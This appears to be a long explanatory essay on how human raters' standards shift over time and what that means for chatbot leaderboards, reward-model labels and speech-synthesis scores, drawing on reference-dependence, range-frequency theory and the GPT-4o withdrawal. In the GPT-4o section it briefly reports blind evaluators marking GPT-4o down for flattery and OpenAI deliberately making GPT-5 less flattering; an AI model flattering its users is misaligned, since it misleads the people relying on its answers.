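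However, the experiment was not a good test of whether people get used to helpfulness, because the warm versions were no more helpful than the cold ones to begin with. Ratings of helpfulness also weren't always stable. Among participants assigned to discuss personal and emotional topics, they fell by 0.28 points a session relative to those of participants discussing politics. A proper test would give one group a more capable model and see whether the model's advantage in rated helpfulness faded.

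Separating q from h is also difficult because the score depends on quality as the rater perceives it. Chen and colleagues point out that raters who look more closely will notice more flaws. An experienced rater might therefore give a frozen model lower scores because they have learned to spot invented references, even if they expect no more of chatbots than they used to. The scores would fall just as they would if the rater's expectations had risen.

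### What counts as exposure?

In the formula, g is the growth in the quality of the answers the rater sees, which may be slower than the growth of the best models. If a rater splits their time evenly between a frozen model and the latest one, which gains 2 points a month, the average quality they see rises by 1 point a month, and so does their reference level. The frozen model's scores then fall half as fast as they would if the reference level kept pace with the latest model.

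Hearing about a model has a different effect from using one. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each do three tasks with one of six models. Each person first read a page that described their model accurately, or described a stronger or weaker one. Before the tasks, people who had read about a stronger model rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one. The difference narrowed with use but did not disappear.

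People who expected a stronger model gave higher scores, though they should have given lower ones if the description had only raised their reference level. Their ratings did fall as they used the model, while the ratings of people who expected a weaker one rose. These changes were associated with whether people felt the model had met their expectations, but had no significant relationship with the graded quality of the work they produced. So a description seems to raise both what people think they are getting and the standard they judge it by, and in a single session the first effect was larger.

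But the descriptions were of the model participants were about to use. A rater who hears that another chatbot has become much better might still judge the one they are rating more harshly. To test this, researchers would need to know which models raters had used and which they had only heard about. The Chatbot Arena records that Chen and colleagues studied don't include this information.

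## What a rising reference level does to choices between two answers

A rising reference level lowers the score of an unchanged answer, but a rater who compares two answers applies the same reference level to both. They prefer A to B if

u(A − h) − u(B − h) > 0

where A and B are the qualities of the answers, h is the reference level, and u converts the distance from h into satisfaction. (Habit strength α is 1 here. A smaller α shifts both answers by less but changes nothing else.)

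Suppose answer A has a quality of 12 and answer B has a quality of 8. If the reference level h is 5, their distances from it are 7 and 3. If h is 15, the distances are −3 and −7. A's distance is 4 higher in both cases. As long as more quality always means more satisfaction, the rater prefers A at every value of h.

The argument holds however h changes, and even if each rater has a different h. It also holds if raters divide by h, since 12/h is larger than 8/h for any positive h. So raters can become much stricter without changing which model they prefer. A strict rater's general severity likewise cancels out of the comparisons used to train reward models.

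But the argument assumes that quality can be measured by one number and that a higher number is always better. It also applies only to which answer the rater prefers, not how strongly.

### How often the better answer wins

Raters sometimes pick the worse answer, because they misread something or because the two are close. With the logistic formula used for Bradley–Terry ratings, the chance of choosing A is

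1 / (1 + exp(−D/4))

Here D is the difference in satisfaction, and the 4 sets how erratic the rater's choices are. If satisfaction rises linearly with quality, D is always 4 in this example, so the rater chooses A 73% of the time whatever their reference level.

Loss aversion makes the line steeper below the reference level than above it. Suppose each point below that level counts 2.25 times as much as a point above it, the ratio that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 from people's choices between gambles.

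| Reference level h | Satisfaction with A | Satisfaction with B | Difference | A chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 73% |
| 10 | 2 | −4.5 | 6.5 | 84% |
| 15 | −6.75 | −15.75 | 9 | 90% |

The stricter rater picks the better answer more often because the 4 points between the answers now fall below what the rater expects, and so count as disappointment. On the Elo scale, a 73% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 174 points and a 90% win rate to about 390. The gap between two unchanged models on a leaderboard could therefore widen just because voters expected more of both.

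Diminishing sensitivity has the opposite effect once both answers are well below the reference level. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) observe that going from a $100 loss to a $200 loss feels like a bigger change than going from $1,100 to $1,200. Similarly, a rater who expects a great deal may find two poor answers about equally bad. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the distance from h, and shortfalls still count 2.25 times as much, the difference between A and B is 0.9 at h = 5, 4.6 at h = 10, 2.1 at h = 15 and 1.0 at h = 30. Choices are most decisive when the reference level lies between the two answers.

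So we can't tell from theory alone whether stricter raters will be more or less decisive. In the 2024 votes on frozen models, Chen and colleagues found no trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes, so either both effects were small or they roughly offset each other.

A "both are bad" button complicates the test because it removes some comparisons from the count. Suppose the stronger model wins 67 of 100 decisive votes, including 10 of 20 on hard prompts that both models handle badly. If voters become stricter and reject both answers on those 20 prompts, the stronger model wins 57 of the remaining 80, or 71%. Its share has risen although nobody has changed their mind about which answer is better. Chen and colleagues point out that the share stays constant only if the comparisons that drop out had the same ordering as those that remain.

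### When answers differ in more than one way

Lambert notes that a reward model has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number. A rater choosing between an accurate answer and a friendly one also has to weigh different qualities against each other, and in that case the reference level can change which answer the rater picks.

In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) proposed a theory of consumer choice in which disadvantages relative to a reference point matter more than advantages. The theory explains why people often reverse their preferences when the reference point changes. We can apply it to raters by giving each attribute its own reference level and weighting shortfalls by 2.25 as before. Suppose answer A has accuracy 8 and warmth 4, and answer B has accuracy 5 and warmth 6.

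In this example, each rater prefers the answer they are used to because losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. A rater used to B sees A as 3 points more accurate, a gain of 3, and 2 points colder, a loss of 4.5. That makes A worth −1.5, compared with 0 for B. A rater used to A sees B as 3 points less accurate, a loss of 6.75, and 2 points warmer, a gain of 2. That makes B worth −4.75, compared with 0 for A.

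| Reference (accuracy, warmth) | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to B (5, 6) | −1.5 | 0 | B |
| 24% of the way from B to A (5.72, 5.52) | −1.14 | −1.14 | Either |
| Used to A (8, 4) | 0 | −4.75 | A |
| Expects nothing (0, 0) | 12 | 11 | A |
| Expects more than either offers (10, 10) | −18 | −20.25 | A |

The last two rows matter for the question of rising standards. Raters with very low or very high expectations choose A. Raters choose B when their reference level has B's particular mix of accuracy and warmth. Attachment to an older model's style could therefore produce this kind of lag, but higher standards across the board wouldn't.

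The reversal doesn't always occur. If A were better on both attributes, raters would choose it from every reference point. Even a rater used to B would choose A if shortfalls counted less than 1.5 times as much as gains.

If a developer replaces B with A, raters used to B will at first vote against A. Their reference level moves towards A as they use it, and they start to prefer A once the level has moved 24% of the way. This happens during the second month at an adjustment rate of 20% a month, and after about three months at Zhou's rate for household spending. At the roughly 5% a session implied by the experiment with warm and cold chatbots, it takes six sessions. Attachment to the familiar would therefore make the labels lag. Those from the first weeks would lead the developer to conclude that the new model was worse, though the same raters would later prefer it.

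But this happens only if the rater uses A. Someone who can keep choosing B will keep seeing B's answers, so their reference level will stay the same and they may never come to prefer A.

Shoppers seem to behave somewhat like these raters. *Reference dependence loss aversion and brand choice* fitted a reference-dependent model to purchases recorded by shop scanners. The model predicted brand choice better than a standard model without reference points, and its estimates showed significant loss aversion. But Blow warns that reference-dependent models can fit virtually any data unless researchers can model the reference points. For example, if a rater prefers the older answer, we can always suppose that they were used to it. We can test that explanation only if someone recorded what the rater was using beforehand.

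For some attributes, a rising reference level can reverse a rater's preference without loss aversion, because more isn't always better. Suppose raters like answers of about the length they are used to. Between answers of 250 and 500 words, a rater used to 300 will prefer the shorter one, and a rater used to 450 will prefer the longer one. The same could be true of warmth, which some people experience as flattery beyond a certain point.

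### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced a model people were used to with one that was better in some ways but colder. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default in ChatGPT for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7. Few people had been using anything else. Before the change, under 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers used the slower "reasoning" models on a given day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Willison, 2025).

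VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on a mathematics test, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had also deliberately made GPT-5 less effusive and less flattering. Users protested within hours, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

Some of the complaints fit the two-attribute example closely. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," in a post that Lai (2026) analysed in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. That user accepted the gain in accuracy but objected to the new model's manner. A Reddit user quoted by VentureBeat thought GPT-5 was much better for research and coding but preferred GPT-4o for building fictional worlds and untangling plots.

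However, people had several reasons to want GPT-4o back, and only some of them concern the quality of its answers. Lai and a colleague coded 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, written between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and some people had given it a name. Thirteen percent described depending on it for work. Others objected mainly to having no choice. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", about half made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice.

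Wu later collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, dated up to March 2026, and used an AI model to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% cited its style or the quality of its responses, and 29% cited users' rights. A post could count in two categories, and 42% of those that mentioned style or quality also mentioned the relationship.

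A person can be attached to a model without thinking that its answers are better than another model's. *The GPT-4o Shock (2025)* argues that people who treat a model as a partner experience its forced replacement as the rupture of a relationship. A rater who compares one answer from each of two unnamed models does not face such a loss.

Knowing which model they were using could also have affected people's judgements. Users who had read that GPT-5 was cold might have noticed coldness more. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models, and had an AI judge score the replies. Average empathy scores were 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.80 and 8.83 for the newer models, too close to distinguish. The newer models were better at detecting a crisis but gave riskier advice.

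Users may still have noticed a real difference. The newest model in the test was GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of the model that had replaced GPT-4o. Scores near 9 also leave little room for one model to stand out, and a reply can validate someone's feelings without having the chatty warmth that users missed.

Blind comparisons by people are better evidence about preferences between answers. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations on personal topics. In each, the evaluator talked to GPT-4o and GPT-5 at once, with the models' names hidden. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. A gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in eight if people had no preference on average, although Surge AI calls it a clear preference. The evaluators found GPT-4o less robotic, but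 they marked it down for flattery in 9% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5.

Other blind results are just as close. One LMArena ranking, for prompts that include images, put GPT-4o 22 points ahead of the chat version of GPT-5, which implies that GPT-4o would win about 53% of the time. On a blind-test website built by an anonymous developer, a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, according to VentureBeat. Those people chose to take part and to post, so the direction of their majority means little. The developer had also told both models to write short answers without formatting, because they were too easy to tell apart otherwise. This makes the test fairer, but it removes part of the style that people were used to. The need for that instruction also suggests that regular users may have recognized the models in other tests that hid only the names.

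The near-even split is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o's answers were much better, or that most people disliked GPT-5's. It is weaker evidence about whether habit affected the votes. A blind test hides a model's reputation, but raters still judge the answers against their own reference level, and someone who had always liked warmth would vote the same way as someone who came to like it over 15 months of using GPT-4o. To distinguish the two, Surge AI or LMArena would have needed to compare people who were used to GPT-4o with people who weren't.

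The later evidence is also ambiguous. If people only needed time to get used to GPT-5, demand for GPT-4o should have faded, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* reported in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But only paying customers could choose it, and they had to select it from a menu. OpenAI had also made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer in response to the complaints. In the example above, raising A's warmth from 4 to 5 immediately wins over a rater used to B, without any change in their reference level.

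Protest posts in Wu's data peaked when OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The protesters may well have been people who had kept using GPT-4o, so little would have shifted their reference level.

The most direct test would be to repeat the blind comparison now, with people who have used newer models for a year. Outside researchers can no longer do this with the version that people missed, because OpenAI removed it from its developer interface in February 2026. Wu points out that the latest dated snapshot of GPT-4o is from November 2024.

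GPT-4o is therefore a plausible but unproven example of people preferring a familiar style. The size of the protest is a poor measure of that preference, since much of the protest was about losing a companion or the ability to choose.

### Thurstone's case for comparison

The case for comparing things instead of scoring them is much older than chatbots. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He assumed that a specimen doesn't look equally good every time someone sees it. Its apparent excellence varies around a typical value, S, with a standard deviation of σ. If a judge prefers specimen 1 to specimen 2 in some share of trials, the distance between them is

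S1 − S2 = x × √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

where x is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to that share (0 for 50%, 1 for 84%), and r is the correlation between the two specimens' fluctuations. When r is 0 and both standard deviations are equal, this is close to the Bradley–Terry method, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.

Thurstone reasoned that a judge in a generous mood will see more excellence in both specimens, which makes the two judgments correlated. Suppose the specimens are truly 1 point apart and both standard deviations are 1. If the correlation, r, is 0, the judge picks the better specimen 76% of the time. If half of the variance comes from a mood that affects both specimens equally, r is 0.5 and the figure rises to 84%. The mood would add error to separate scores, but it cancels out when the judge compares the two specimens. A rising reference level is like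 a mood that lasts for months, so a side-by-side choice should remove its effect in the same way.

Thurstone also saw that this could fail, because an unusually good specimen can make the one beside it look worse. That makes r negative and exaggerates the difference between them. He expected this contrast effect to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting or children's drawings, and chatbot answers are at least as complicated.

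Thurstone's other reservation is more relevant to GPT-4o. He thought the method could combine many people's judgements, provided the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimens. Raters used to different chatbots could be split in this way, with some favouring warmth and others brevity. The average of their votes would then depend on how many of each kind took part.

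### Comparing with a remembered answer

Chen and colleagues predict stable rankings because someone choosing between two answers on the screen doesn't need to keep a standard in mind. But a rater could instead compare each answer with one they remember. They might think the first answer is worse than what their usual chatbot would write, think the second is worse still, and vote for the first.

If quality is one number and the rater remembers the standard accurately, judging each answer separately against the standard h doesn't change their order. A is the better answer, so A − h is still larger than B − h. The objection has more force when the rater's private verdicts are crude. Suppose a rater notes only whether each answer meets the standard, and picks at random if both pass or both fail. With A at 12 and B at 8, this rater chooses A when h is 10, but guesses when h is 5 or 15. As the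 standard rose, the rater would go from guessing to choosing correctly and back to guessing.

Whether raters use a remembered standard also matters when the answers have different strengths, because the reversal in the two-attribute example depends on that standard. A rater who looked only at the two answers would weigh 3 points of accuracy against 2 points of warmth the same way whichever chatbot they had used before.

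For a rising reference level to affect these choices, raters would have to remember answers in general, not just the last one. Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters were no harsher right after seeing a strong model. An experiment could test for this longer memory by randomly assigning people to a warm or an accurate chatbot for a month, then asking both groups to choose between the same pairs of answers, with the models unnamed. The groups should make similar choices if people compare only what is on the screen. If each group leans towards the style it has been using, then reference levels affect side-by-side choices too.

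## Range effects and other causes that look like habit

Ratings of an unchanged answer can fall from one year to the next even if no rater's reference level has changed. The later raters may have seen the answer alongside better ones, or they may have learned to spot its mistakes. If the raters scored a named chatbot instead of a saved answer, the company may have changed the chatbot. To distinguish these causes from habit, we need to know which raters become stricter, how quickly, and towards which answers.

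### Scores that depend on the rest of the session

A *range effect* occurs when people spread their scores over the whole scale, so an item's score depends on what else they are judging. A well-known explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965. In *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, Mellers and Birnbaum (1982) describe it as a compromise between people's tendency to divide the distance between the worst and best items into equal steps and their tendency to try to use each score about equally often.

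In a simplified form, an item's place on the scale is

w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (rank)

Both the position and the rank run from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best, and w is the weight people give to the range. The table shows the marks an answer with a quality of 60 gets when w is 0.5 and the scale runs from 1 to 5.

| Qualities of the five answers in the session | Position in the range | Rank | Mark |
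|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, **60**, 100 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 3.7 |
| 0, **60**, 80, 90, 100 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 40, **60**, 80, 90, 100 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 2.2 |

The best and worst answers are the same in the top two rows, but the mark drops by a point because more of the other answers are better. Replacing the worst answer with a decent one lowers the mark by another half point.

Mellers and Birnbaum demonstrated the effect by asking students to rate how dark squares filled with dots looked. All the students saw the same six squares, which had between 12 and 90 dots, but some saw them among five lighter squares and others among five darker ones. The students who saw the lighter squares rated the six common squares as darker than the other students did.

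In a second experiment, students compared two squares at a time and judged how much darker one was than the other. The other squares in the set no longer distorted the results. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that the rest of the set had changed how students turned their impressions into numbers, but not the impressions themselves. This supports the case for side-by-side choices, where a range effect should cancel out just as a rising reference level does.

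However, in a third experiment students compared unlike things, the darkness of a square and the size of a circle, and this time the other squares did affect the result. Perhaps people can only make such a comparison by asking how dark the square is for a square and how big the circle is for a circle. A rater who weighs one answer's accuracy against another's warmth faces a similar problem, so range effects could change which answer they choose.

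### Old voices among new ones

Researchers in speech synthesis, the technology that makes computers read text aloud, have long asked people to score systems that keep improving. They usually report a mean opinion score, the average of the marks from 1 to 5 that listeners give to recordings. Listeners hear the recordings one at a time, so each mark is an absolute judgement.

In 2018, the developers of the speech synthesis system Tacotron 2 reported a mean opinion score of 4.53 and described its speech as close to natural. Other researchers reported scores of 4.20 for it in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, warn that the three scores are not comparable because the studies used different listeners, sentences, training data and even steps on the rating scale. We would expect a decline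 like this if listeners had got used to better synthetic speech, but these scores can't establish that as the cause.

Cooper and Yamagishi's experiments are more informative because they deliberately varied which systems listeners heard in a session. In an earlier study, *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), they had collected recordings of 187 "systems", mostly from contests held between 2008 and 2020, though a few were recordings of human speech. Each of 304 listeners rated one sample from every system. For the 2023 study, they took the best 93 systems, then the best 46, 23 and 11, and had new listeners rate each set, with no one taking part in more than one test.

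In the original test of 187 systems, no sample from the best 11 received a mark of 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and the lowest-ranked of the 11 scored 1.28 points less than it had in the original test.

The weakest systems in each set fell the most, while a few of the best rose slightly, as we would expect if listeners were spreading their marks over the scale. A general rise in standards would have lowered every system's score. Even among the best 11, listeners gave more high marks than low ones, so they didn't spread their marks completely and kept some sense of absolute quality.

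The 1.28-point drop probably overstates the effect. It is the largest of many, and systems picked for their high scores tend to score lower on a second test because some of the first scores were high by chance. The original listeners were also Japanese, while the new ones were native English speakers. Comparing the new tests with each other avoids this difference in listeners. The same system's score had already fallen by 0.89 points when English speakers heard it among 23 systems, so narrowing the set from 23 to 11 lowered its score by about another 0.4 points.

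The speech researcher Sébastien Le Maguer and two colleagues had earlier asked listeners to rate three systems from a 2013 contest alongside four modern ones based on neural networks. According to Cooper and Yamagishi's summary, the three old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013 but kept the same order. One of the differences between them was no longer statistically significant, as might happen if the presence of better voices led listeners to rate the older ones closer together at the bottom of the scale.

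Listeners in that test heard better voices during the session and had also had several more years of hearing better voices elsewhere, so a range effect, habit or both could have lowered the scores. The team later ran four experiments based on the same contest. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary by ADAPT, the research centre where two of the team worked, emphasizes the effect of the session, describing the mean opinion score as relative to the better and worse systems that listeners hear in the same test.

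The 2021 scores also correlated closely with the scores that listeners had originally given the same systems, at 0.91 to 0.99 depending on the contest. Two sets of scores can have a perfect correlation of 1 even if every score in one set is a point lower. So the correlations show that listeners still largely agreed about which systems were better, but not that they were equally strict. The typical difference between a system's old and new scores was between 0.09 and 0.77 points, depending on the contest. Both habit and range effects predict that scores will shift while the order of the systems stays stable.

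### Why a change within one session is not yet a habit

A range effect depends only on the items in front of the rater, so it should disappear when those items change. A habit has to last into the next session, so a rater who has spent a month with better answers should give the same set of items lower marks than before.

Cooper and Yamagishi gave different sets of voices to people with no known difference in past experience. To test for habit, a researcher could instead vary the experience and keep the material the same. One group would use a strong chatbot for a month while another used a weak one, and then both would score the same 20 answers in the same order. A range effect predicts equal marks, because everyone sees the same range, while habit predicts lower marks from the people who used the strong chatbot.

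A rater's first verdict is also useful, because the session has not yet given them anything to compare with. If people who start rating in 2026 are stricter from their first verdict than people who started in 2023, a range effect within the session can't be the reason. On Arena, a range effect should also make voters harsher just after they see a strong model, but as noted above, Chen and colleagues found that they were not.

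The two explanations are harder to tell apart if people compare an answer with every answer they remember. Range-frequency theory then predicts that an old model's scores will fall as better models appear, which is why Chen and colleagues cite it alongside theories of adaptation. But the theory's predictions depend partly on an answer's rank, while the habit formula uses only its distance from the average of past quality. If a rater sees ten new models that are all better than an old one, the old model drops ten places in the ranking whether the new ones are slightly better or much better. Under the habit formula, its score would fall further if they were much better.

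### How speech researchers deal with the problem now

In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) advise reviewers not to compare scores across studies and tell them that a single mean opinion score is not meaningful on its own. Researchers who want to show that their system beats a rival should have the same listeners rate both.

Some researchers try to control the range instead. *A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish* (2025) describes a test in which listeners heard voices in batches of five and could compare them before rating them. Every batch included a wide range of quality, so no listener rated a batch of uniformly good voices.

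*MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) keeps the context fixed. Listeners rate one system at a time, alongside two recordings that stay the same throughout the test: clean speech and a poor-quality "anchor". In two tests of speech-compression systems, the scores were within 3.4 points, on a 100-point scale, of those from a standard method in which listeners hear all the systems together.

A fixed context still affects the scores. When Lechler and Balić replaced the poor anchor with a better one, the other systems' scores fell. To track quality over a long period, they suggest rescaling each round's scores so that the anchor and the clean speech always have the same values. That would correct for listeners becoming harsher or more lenient across the whole scale, whether from habit or another cause.

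Lechler and Balić treat rising expectations as a separate problem from range effects, writing that what counts as "excellent" changes as listeners hear better systems. But the only study they cite for this is Le Maguer's re-test of the 2013 systems, in which listeners heard the old and new voices together. Research on speech synthesis therefore provides good evidence of range effects but much weaker evidence of habit.

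A change in who is rating can also lower the average score. In *MOS-Bias*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that men consistently gave speech higher scores than women did. If a panel went from mostly men to mostly women, its average would fall without anyone becoming stricter. Researchers can rule this out by following the same raters over time.

### When bad answers become rare

People may also widen their idea of what is bad as bad examples become scarce. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, blue dots became rare after the first 200 trials. These students started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who saw an unchanging mix did not.

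The students in this experiment knew that the mix might vary. In follow-up experiments, Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and told some to be consistent and paid them for it. The effect persisted, and it also occurred when the change was sudden. It reversed when blue dots became more common.

The same thing happened with less clear-cut concepts. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening. When people reviewed 240 proposals for scientific studies and the unethical ones became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

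If raters behave like this, they will reject more mediocre answers as models improve and terrible answers disappear. The share of answers they call bad could then hold steady through years of progress. Habit would have much the same effect, so we cannot tell which of the two caused a harsher verdict on an old model. It is worrying for work with paid raters that neither instructions nor money prevented the change, because those are the usual ways to keep raters consistent.

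Range-frequency theory may explain this effect too. When most dots are purple, a bluish-purple dot ranks among the bluest a person has seen. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor cite a later study by Levari. In that study, the effect shrank or vanished when the remaining blue dots covered a wider range, so that the ambiguous dots kept their relative position.

The mix of items people see may change their impressions as well as the labels they choose. A 2025 conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports that range-frequency theory can predict the size and timing of the shift in colour labels. It also reports that the mix affected people's judgements of how similar the colours were, which they made without naming them. Mellers and Birnbaum had found no such change in the underlying impressions of dot patterns.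 If raters' impressions of answers can shift, side-by-side choices might offer less protection than the dot-pattern results suggest.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. The 51 people in the analysis called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, as in the original study, but fewer when they were told after each dot whether they had been right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious.

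Feedback provides a way to separate scarcity from habit. Suppose a company tells its raters after each verdict whether an expert panel agreed, and the panel's standard never changes. If the raters had been drifting because of habit, the feedback should hold them near the panel's standard. If they had been drifting because bad answers were becoming scarce, and the experiment with dots is a good guide, they should instead become too lenient and miss some of them. Arena's voters don't get this feedback, since the site tells them which models they saw but not which verdict was right.

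A company could also test how quickly standards change by giving raters who have become strict a session in which half the answers are poor. If they were strict because poor answers had become rare, their standards should relax within the session. If they were strict because their reference level had risen over months, their standards should barely move in an hour. Albrecht and Spektor note that researchers don't yet know whether the effect outlasts the mix of items that caused it. If it doesn't, it could still produce a trend over many months, but only by building up again in each rating session.

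The effect may also not apply to every concept. In a 2022 study, women who saw more and more images of thin bodies became more likely to call other bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organization that repeats published psychology experiments, repeated this one in 2024 with 201 women and found no significant effect. It attributes this to the design, which included few images in the range where judgements were most likely to shift, so the result is only weak evidence against the original finding. Albrecht and Spektor cite a more puzzling result, in which the effect appeared for women's bodies but not for men's. Experiments with coloured dots are therefore not enough to show that the effect applies to chatbot answers.

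### Learning to notice more flaws

Experienced raters may mark a frozen model down because they have learned to spot its flaws, not because they expect more of it. Chen and colleagues call a voter "pickier" in both cases, since either change makes "both are bad" votes more likely.

Answers without flaws could distinguish practice from habit, because practice lowers the scores of flawed answers only, while habit lowers the scores of all answers. For example, a casual reader would give two answers 8 out of 10 each if one was sound and the other contained two invented references that the reader missed. A practised reader who spots the inventions might give the sound answer 8 and the other 5. A casual reader whose standard had risen by 2 points would give both answers 6.

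Two recent speech studies show these patterns in real ratings, though neither is about practice or habit. In *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages* (2026), older and younger listeners with good hearing gave clean speech similar scores, but the younger ones scored distorted speech lower. Older listeners with hearing loss gave lower scores than older listeners with good hearing to clean and distorted speech alike. The average difference was about 10 points for those with the mildest loss and 18 for the rest.

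The difference Ren and colleagues found between men's and women's ratings also depends on quality. It was widest for poor recordings and shrank as quality improved, so women seem to have penalized flaws more heavily. Adding the same number of points to every woman's score would therefore overcorrect the good recordings and undercorrect the bad ones. A developer correcting for raters' growing experience would face the same problem.

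Developers can measure how closely raters read by planting errors in some answers and asking raters to mark any they find. If raters find more errors each year, they are reading more closely. If they find the same number but give lower scores, their standard has probably risen.

The difference matters because closer reading makes labels more accurate. If raters in 2023 missed an invented reference and raters in 2026 catch it, the old label is wrong, and a developer who adjusted the new labels to match the old ones would remove information. If only the standard has changed, both labels are right about the answer, and the developer needs to know when each was made to interpret them.

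Closer reading can also change which of two answers a rater prefers, while a rising reference level does not. A casual reader may choose a fluent answer over a plainer one until they learn that the fluent model invents its sources. On Arena, closer reading should change how often one unchanged model beats another. The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed steady in 2024, which fits a higher standard better than closer reading. However, the share would also be flat if voters had learned to spot flaws equally common in both models.

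### Strong answers that look alike

Raters may eventually be unable to see that one answer is better than another. Most volunteers can check a sum but not a proof in research mathematics. Once both answers look faultless to the rater, further improvement doesn't raise the scores, so a plot of them will be flat, just as it would be if raters' standards were rising with quality.

If habit is the cause, raters in side-by-side comparisons still choose the better model about as often as before, but if they can't see the difference, they choose it closer to half the time. Suppose a new model has a 400-point Elo lead among people who can judge its answers, and so wins 91% of the time. If only one voter in five can judge them and the rest pick at random, it wins 58% of the time, which would give it a leaderboard lead of about 57 points. Comparative labels, like scores, would therefore understate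 progress.

Frozen models provide a further check, because raters who could tell two chatbots apart in 2023 should still be able to do so in 2026, however good the latest models are. A limit on what raters can perceive therefore doesn't explain why an old model's scores would fall, though it might explain why new models' scores stop rising.

Speech researchers have already met this limit, at least when listeners score single sentences. Bailly, André and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* that these listeners can no longer distinguish the best computer voices from recordings of people. Listeners still find weaknesses when they closely compare versions of the same sentence.

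The scores may therefore stop showing differences between systems long before listeners stop hearing them. Lechler and Balić found that ordinary five-point scores could not separate neighbouring systems at the top of the range, while scores given next to a fixed reference and anchor separated most of them. Cooper and Yamagishi had found something similar in 2023. When listeners heard all 187 systems, only two pairs among the best 11 differed significantly, but when listeners heard just those 11, 25 pairs did. Before concluding that raters can't tell two strong chatbots apart, a developer should have them compare the answers side by side, and on harder prompts.

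### Judgements made up on the spot

Raters sometimes form an opinion only when asked for one, using whatever comes to mind. Few people have a settled view on whether a joke about a politician counts as harmful, or on how natural a computer voice sounds on a scale from 1 to 5.

In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing drew their attention to the chance of winning, and pricing drew it to the size of the prize. Raters may similarly score one answer higher and choose the other, even within the same hour. A disagreement between scores and choices therefore doesn't by itself show that standards have moved.

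Speech ratings show signs of this. Cooper and Yamagishi cite research in which listeners gave the same recording different scores depending on whether they heard it alone, in a paragraph or in a dialogue. The scores from these settings did not necessarily correlate. Cooper and colleagues warn that "naturalness" is poorly defined, and that researchers often report naturalness scores when they asked listeners about something else.

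Judgements made up on the spot should vary without a consistent direction. If a rater sees the same answer twice in one day and changes their verdict, the new verdict should be more lenient about as often as it is harsher. If habit is the cause, verdicts should change slightly from day to day, mostly in the same direction, and the changes should add up over months. Judgements made on the spot can still shift in one direction when the question changes. A company that rewrites its rating instructions may get harsher labels the next day, so researchers need to know the date of every revision.

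Random variation can still distort labels decided by majority vote. Suppose five raters vote three to two that an answer is harmful, but two of the three who called it harmful would change their verdict if asked again. If a developer removes those two for being inconsistent, the remaining raters vote two to one that the answer is harmless, so the label flips although no one's standards have changed. A developer who started filtering raters this way in 2026 could mistake the difference from the 2025 labels for drift in raters' standards.

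### Tiredness, mood and moral views

Raters who are tired or in a hurry may also miss errors, or give everything a middling score to finish sooner. These effects should depend on how long someone has been working and mostly disappear after a rest, whereas habit should still be present the next morning.

States like these are a poor explanation for a trend that lasts many months, since about as many people are tired in March as in October. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) describe a speech test that was run on five different days with five groups of listeners, and the results agreed well. A company could still create a trend by steadily increasing its raters' workload, so it should compare labels from the start of each shift.

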